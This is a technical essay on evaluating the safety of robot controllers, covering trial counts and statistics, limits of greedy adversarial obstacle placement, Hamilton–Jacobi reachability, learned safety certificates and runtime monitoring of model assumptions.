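Showing that one controller is safer than another can take more runs than bounding the failure rate of either. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each controller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for differences smaller than ten points.

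According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), hardware tests of robot arms and hands often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a stricter protocol, in which a team at TRI runs each controller on hardware 50 times per task and condition, in random order and with blind evaluation. The team warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers "are measuring statistical noise".

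Recording a graded score instead of a pass or fail can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with a continuous score. In an obstacle trial, the natural score is the lowest safety margin in each run. But a better average margin doesn't always mean fewer violations. A robot that always keeps a 5 cm margin has a lower average than one that usually keeps 30 cm but occasionally violates the safety limit.

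Testers can also look at the results after every run and stop once they are clear. Without a correction for the repeated checks, this produces false positives, because a tester who keeps checking will eventually see a lucky streak. *Sequential tests* make that correction. *Physical AI* reports that one such test, which compares controllers over 10 to 50 trials, cut the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy.

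*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to obtain a confidence interval for real performance. The method assumes that the real test environments are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so a team could use it with random starts and a fixed blocker rule, but not with obstacle paths that a search selected for being hard.

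### Failures too rare to show by testing

None of these savings is large enough for very low failure rates. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each passes 100 people a day. If one encounter in a million ends in a collision, the fleet will have about 36 collisions a year. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester would need three million runs without a collision. At five minutes each, those runs would take more than 28 years of continuous testing.

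To support a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs if none fails and 473 if one does, an increase of nearly 60%. The percentage increase is about the same for lower failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini described this limit for critical software in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli, working separately. The car industry has faced it too. Weng and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive at least hundreds of millions of miles safely to demonstrate its reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They expect legged robots to need testing on a similar scale.

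## Why the hardest test found is not the worst case

Akella and colleagues claim that each test from their placement rule is "provably the most difficult test of system behavior at that system state". The proof supports less than these words suggest. The rule selects the obstacle position with the lowest M, the best safe progress in the model, so that position is the hardest by definition. Most of the proof shows that a lowest M exists.

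The claim also applies only "at that system state". For the hardware trial, Akella and colleagues calculated the blockers' positions in advance and describe them as the hardest while the quadruped walks within a grid cell. But the hardest pair of corners can change inside a cell. Suppose the barrier gain is 1 per second and the goal is at (3.5, 2.5), as in the earlier worked example. When the robot is at (2.3, 1.7), blockers at (3, 2) and (2, 2) limit its best safe progress to 0.51 m/s. At (2.7, 1.3), in the same cell, this pair allows 1.41 m/s, and the hardest pair is (3, 2) and (3, 1). If the trial used one pair per cell, that pair was the hardest in only part of the cell. Akella and colleagues also say that moving the blockers between grid points as the robot changes cells "should likewise be more difficult", but they don't prove it.

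### A patient obstacle at a fork

The rule is greedy because it minimises the robot's immediate progress and ignores what a later move could achieve. A grid with two rows of six cells shows what this can miss. A wall separates the rows except at the two ends. The robot starts at the bottom left, and the goal is at the bottom right. The bottom row is a direct corridor of five steps, and the route through the top row takes seven. The tester can place one obstacle, once, at either the corridor's entrance (the second cell) or its exit (the fifth). The robot always takes the shortest clear route.

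Progress is the reduction in the number of columns and rows between the robot and the goal. At the start, a step into the corridor gains 1. An obstacle at the entrance rules out that step, so the best safe move is to stand still, and M falls from 1 to 0. An obstacle at the exit leaves M at 1. The greedy tester therefore blocks the entrance immediately, and the robot goes around through the top row and reaches the goal after seven steps.

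A patient tester lets the robot walk three steps into the corridor and then closes the exit in front of it. The robot has to walk three steps back and seven steps around, for a total of 13 including the three steps in. With a deadline of ten steps, the robot passes the greedy test but fails the patient one.

Akella and colleagues' N-step version looks further ahead, but it doesn't find the patient move. The table gives M at the start of the run for each of the tester's options, assuming that the calculation checks safety at every step:

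| Steps ahead | No obstacle yet | Obstacle at entrance | Obstacle at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The N-step version keeps the obstacle's position fixed throughout the prediction, so an obstacle that is off the floor now stays off it. Waiting therefore never scores lower than both alternatives. At five steps, closing the exit scores the same as closing the entrance, but closing the exit at the start would only send the robot through the top row, again in seven steps.

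Looking further ahead does help when comparing fixed obstacle positions. An obstacle that forces the robot into a two-step detour and one that forces it into a twenty-step detour can look equally hard one step ahead, because each blocks the next step forward. Predicting further ahead can show the difference.

Akella and colleagues concede this limit and explain that a global version would have to optimise over whole sequences of commands. For nonlinear robots, this makes the inner problem non-convex, so it would be hard to show that the whole problem has a solution. Obstacles make the inner problem non-convex even when the robot's model is linear, because passing a blocker on the left or on the right may be safe while the average of the two paths runs into it.

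### A moving obstacle that the rule treats as parked

The rule treats every obstacle as stationary, so a robot outside the required clearance can always satisfy the barrier condition by standing still. M therefore can't fall below zero for that robot, and a stationary blocker gets the same score as one moving fast toward the robot from the same spot.

A robot that stands still on a real floor can be hit. If the margin is 0.407 m and the blocker advances at 0.5 m/s, the violation begins after about 0.8 seconds.

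The rule also ignores what happens between grid points, so the hardest moment may come while the blocker is still moving to the position counted as hardest. Suppose the robot is in the middle of its cell, at (2.5, 1.5), and a blocker moves from (3, 1) to (3, 2). The margin is 0.407 m at either corner, but halfway between them the blocker is only 0.5 m from the robot and the margin falls to 0.2 m. A blocker that took the diagonal from (2, 1) to (3, 2) would hit the robot.

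If the tester instead adds the obstacles' positions to the state and chooses their velocities, as Akella and colleagues suggest, the rule can take this movement into account. In the worked example, let the blocker at (3, 2) be straight ahead and free to advance at up to 0.5 m/s. The barrier condition becomes

approach speed + 0.5 ≤ 0.407,

so the best safe progress drops from 0.407 to −0.093 m/s. The robot now has to retreat at about 9 cm/s, which the original rule could never have required at that distance.

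The existence proof seems to extend to this version, because Akella and colleagues already cover tests that add a term to the robot's equations of motion, and the blocker's velocity enters the enlarged equations in the same way. But the tester would still choose only the next velocity, so the blocker would charge at the robot whenever that reduced M, and it wouldn't wait beside a corridor.

### A walking robot modelled as a point

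The trial's model lets the quadruped change velocity instantly, so its current velocity isn't part of the state. The rule therefore puts the blockers in the same place whether the robot is standing still or walking.

This rule can pick the wrong corner. Suppose the robot from the earlier stopping example, which walks at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.55 m to stop, is in the middle of its cell and heading for (3, 1) to get around something. The rule still sends a single blocker to (3, 2), which lies between the robot and the goal but at right angles to the robot's direction of travel. A blocker that appeared at (3, 1) would be 0.707 m ahead, so the robot would stop 0.157 m from it, which is 0.14 m less than the required clearance. In the model, a blocker at (3, 1) doesn't restrict progress.

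Delay can also make a command unsafe that the model calls safe. Suppose that a robot approaches a stationary blocker as fast as the barrier condition permits, but acts on a margin that is τ seconds old. It keeps out of the required clearance only if

barrier gain × τ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

With a gain of 1 per second and a delay of 0.3 s, their product is 0.3 and the robot stays outside. With a gain of 2 per second and the same delay, a robot that starts with a margin of 0.407 m ends up nearly 5 cm inside. Without the delay, it would not have broken the rule at either gain.

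If a slow reaction caused the violation in the blocking trial, the blocker exposed a real weakness, but its position was chosen without taking that weakness into account.

The same group's measurements of the sim-to-real gap offer only a partial answer, because they cover only the conditions tested. Akella and colleagues limited their quadruped's walking commands to 0.15 m/s in either direction and its turning commands to 0.3 rad/s, so their figure for the gap gives little information about a robot that has to jump aside at 1 m/s.

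### A controller that falls short of the ideal

M is an upper limit on any controller's safe progress, but a particular robot may do worst at a position where M is not lowest. Suppose one obstacle position allows progress of 0.4 m/s in a straight line, and another allows 0.6 m/s through a narrow gap. The first position is harder under the rule, but a planner that avoids narrow gaps, as the older ANYmal program sometimes did, would make no progress in the second.

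The fork gives a similar result for a whole run. Add a cautious robot that never enters a corridor if the tester could still close the exit. It always uses the top row:

| Test | Shortest-route robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| Greedy obstacle | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Patient obstacle | 13 steps | 7 steps |

The greedy test can't distinguish the two robots, although only one of them is vulnerable. The table also shows that the patient obstacle isn't harder for every controller. It does no better than the greedy one against an ideal controller, which would reason as the cautious robot does. A tester looking for this particular robot's worst case has to know or learn how the robot chooses its route.

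Akella and colleagues call a search that ignores the controller "dually useful", meaning that it complements methods that simulate the actual software rather than replacing them. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than "maximally difficult tests of system behavior", because the system's behaviour includes the controller's.

### Friction, light and other conditions

The tester can search only over the variables in d, which omits conditions such as friction that can decide whether a run fails. If a wet floor halves the example robot's braking to 1 m/s², its stopping distance rises from 0.55 m to 0.80 m. With a stationary blocker 1 m ahead, the robot satisfies the rule by 15 cm on a dry floor and breaks it by 10 cm on a wet one. A tester who tried every blocker position on the dry floor could still miss this failure.

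Some conditions also change which position is hardest. Low sun from the left might make a robot's cameras detect a blocker on that side much later than one on the right. In the worked example, the corners to the left and right of the robot have the same M, so the rule does not favor the left corner, even when it is more dangerous.

Akella and colleagues' extension to friction and motor failures lets a tester move some of these conditions into d. The model must then include how each one affects the robot's motion, which is possible for friction, at least roughly. But if the tester added a lamp's brightness to d, M would be the same at every setting, because M assumes that the robot knows exactly where every obstacle is.

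### What reachability analysis guarantees

Formal verification seems to offer a way out. For moving robots, a common method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis*, the basis of the HJ filter in the drone trial. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, describe its basic form. For each state x, the method calculates the lowest margin that the robot will meet over the next T seconds if it uses the best possible commands:

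V(x, T) = max over commands of (min over the next T seconds of h).

The state is safe for T seconds if V isn't negative. To account for an adversary, the calculation also includes a disturbance that lowers V as much as possible within a stated limit. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026), the disturbance can even respond to the robot's command as the robot gives it.

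The calculation works backwards in time, so it avoids the short-sightedness of the greedy rule. In the fork, a program can do something similar by starting from the goal. With 12 cells and three possibilities for the obstacle (unused, at the entrance or at the exit), it has only 36 situations to evaluate. The results would show that a robot entering the corridor can need 13 steps, while one taking the top row never needs more than seven.

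The guarantee depends on the limit that the researchers place on the disturbance. In the earlier example of a robot that backs away at 0.6 m/s from an obstacle advancing at up to 1.0 m/s, the margin shrinks by at most 0.4 m every second, so

V = h − 0.4T.

A robot with a margin of 0.9 m is then safe for two seconds, with 0.1 m to spare. If the obstacle can really move at 1.2 m/s, the robot loses 1.2 m of margin in that time, and the same state is unsafe. Both calculations are correct, but they don't determine which speed is right.

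Borquez and colleagues' experiments show the same dependence on a walking robot. Their Unitree Go1 had to weave between poles, climb a slope, crawl under a bar and cross slippery ground. They modeled the robot with four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for forward speed) and treated everything else as a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s. They set this limit from empirical estimates, so the formal guarantee rests partly on measurements.

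In simulation they pushed the robot off course and compared their planner with others, in 100 trials at each level of disturbance. One of the others optimised the next 2.5 seconds of motion, and another did the same with a control barrier function added. The table shows the share of runs reaching the goal that had no collision:

| Added disturbance | Reachability planner | 2.5-second planner | 2.5-second planner with barrier function |
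|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% |

The reachability planner was clearly the safest at the highest level, but it still collided in about a fifth of those runs. The added disturbance was below the 0.5 m/s that its guarantee allowed for. Borquez and colleagues explain that this limit also had to cover the difference between the planned and actual walking, so the total could exceed it. If the largest push was 0.4 m/s, only 0.1 m/s remained for everything else. The overlaps with obstacles were shallow, and their peak depth averaged 4.8 cm, which is within the error of a calculation on a 10 cm grid.

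In ten reported trials on the real Go1, people pushed or held back the robot, and it reached the goal every time without a collision. The stated guarantee holds only while walking errors, position errors and outside forces together stay within the assumed limit, and while numerical errors stay small. The planner also knew the obstacles in advance, and none of them chased the robot.

According to *From Space to Time* (2025), an earlier method would not preserve safety where disturbances vary across the environment, because it assumes the same disturbance limit everywhere and at all times. A limit measured on carpet, for example, may be too small for a wet patch in the middle of the room.

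The calculation could in principle include the blockers, but it would take far too long. Borquez and colleagues' grid had 980,000 points (70 × 70 × 40 × 5) and took about seven hours to process. If each of two blockers could be at any of 70 × 70 positions, the grid would have 24 million times as many points and, at the same speed, would take about 19,000 years. Jang and Xiao put the practical limit for grid methods at about six state variables, and the Go1 with two blockers would need at least eight.

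### Certificates that a network has learned

To avoid this computation, researchers train neural networks to estimate V. The robot then uses this estimate, but the theorem applies only to the exact function. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) states that its framework can't currently provide formal safety guarantees because it learns the safety function for complex systems.

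If the network wrongly estimates that a safe state is unsafe, the robot loses some freedom to move. The opposite error is more dangerous because the safety filter may not intervene in time. Jang and Xiao report that ordinary training produces both kinds of error, and that the dangerous kind is concentrated in situations the training data rarely covers, such as crowded clusters of obstacles. An adversarial obstacle could steer the robot towards these situations.

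To address this, they train the network to stay below the true value of V, so that its mistakes are mostly cautious. They also search for inputs at which the network breaks the required inequality and retrain it on the worst ones. In simulation this nearly eliminated collisions. They describe the theorem as a target for training and do not claim that the finished network satisfies it. Their search for counterexamples is a form of falsification, so it can miss some.

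The learned version of LEAP has the same weakness, and So and colleagues warn that their guarantees "do not automatically extend to the learned certificate". Much as in obstacle tests, the trained adversary finds one way to cause a failure, and the effort this takes is only an upper bound on the least effort needed. Suppose the best attack it finds takes 0.60 m, in the units of the earlier lunge example, while a better attack would take 0.40 m. With a budget of 0.50 m, the robot would carry on as normal if it relied on the 0.60 m estimate, when it should already have switched to its fallback.

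The estimate also uses a classifier to predict whether the adversary can cause a failure. If the classifier predicts that it can't, the state gets a fixed high safety score. A wrong prediction could therefore give a vulnerable state one of the highest scores available.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Their proofs use symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as top speed and reaction time, so a team that measures a longer reaction time can insert the new value without redoing the proofs, but the team still has to take that measurement.

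Mitsch and colleagues also describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that check a real robot while it runs. In a blocking trial, such a monitor could check whether each blocker stayed below its assumed top speed and whether the quadruped braked as hard as the model predicted. If the margin became negative just after the robot took 0.5 s to respond instead of an assumed 0.3 s, the team would know which assumption had failed. If every monitored assumption held and the margin still became negative, the team would have to look for an error in the software or measurements, or for a condition missing from the model.
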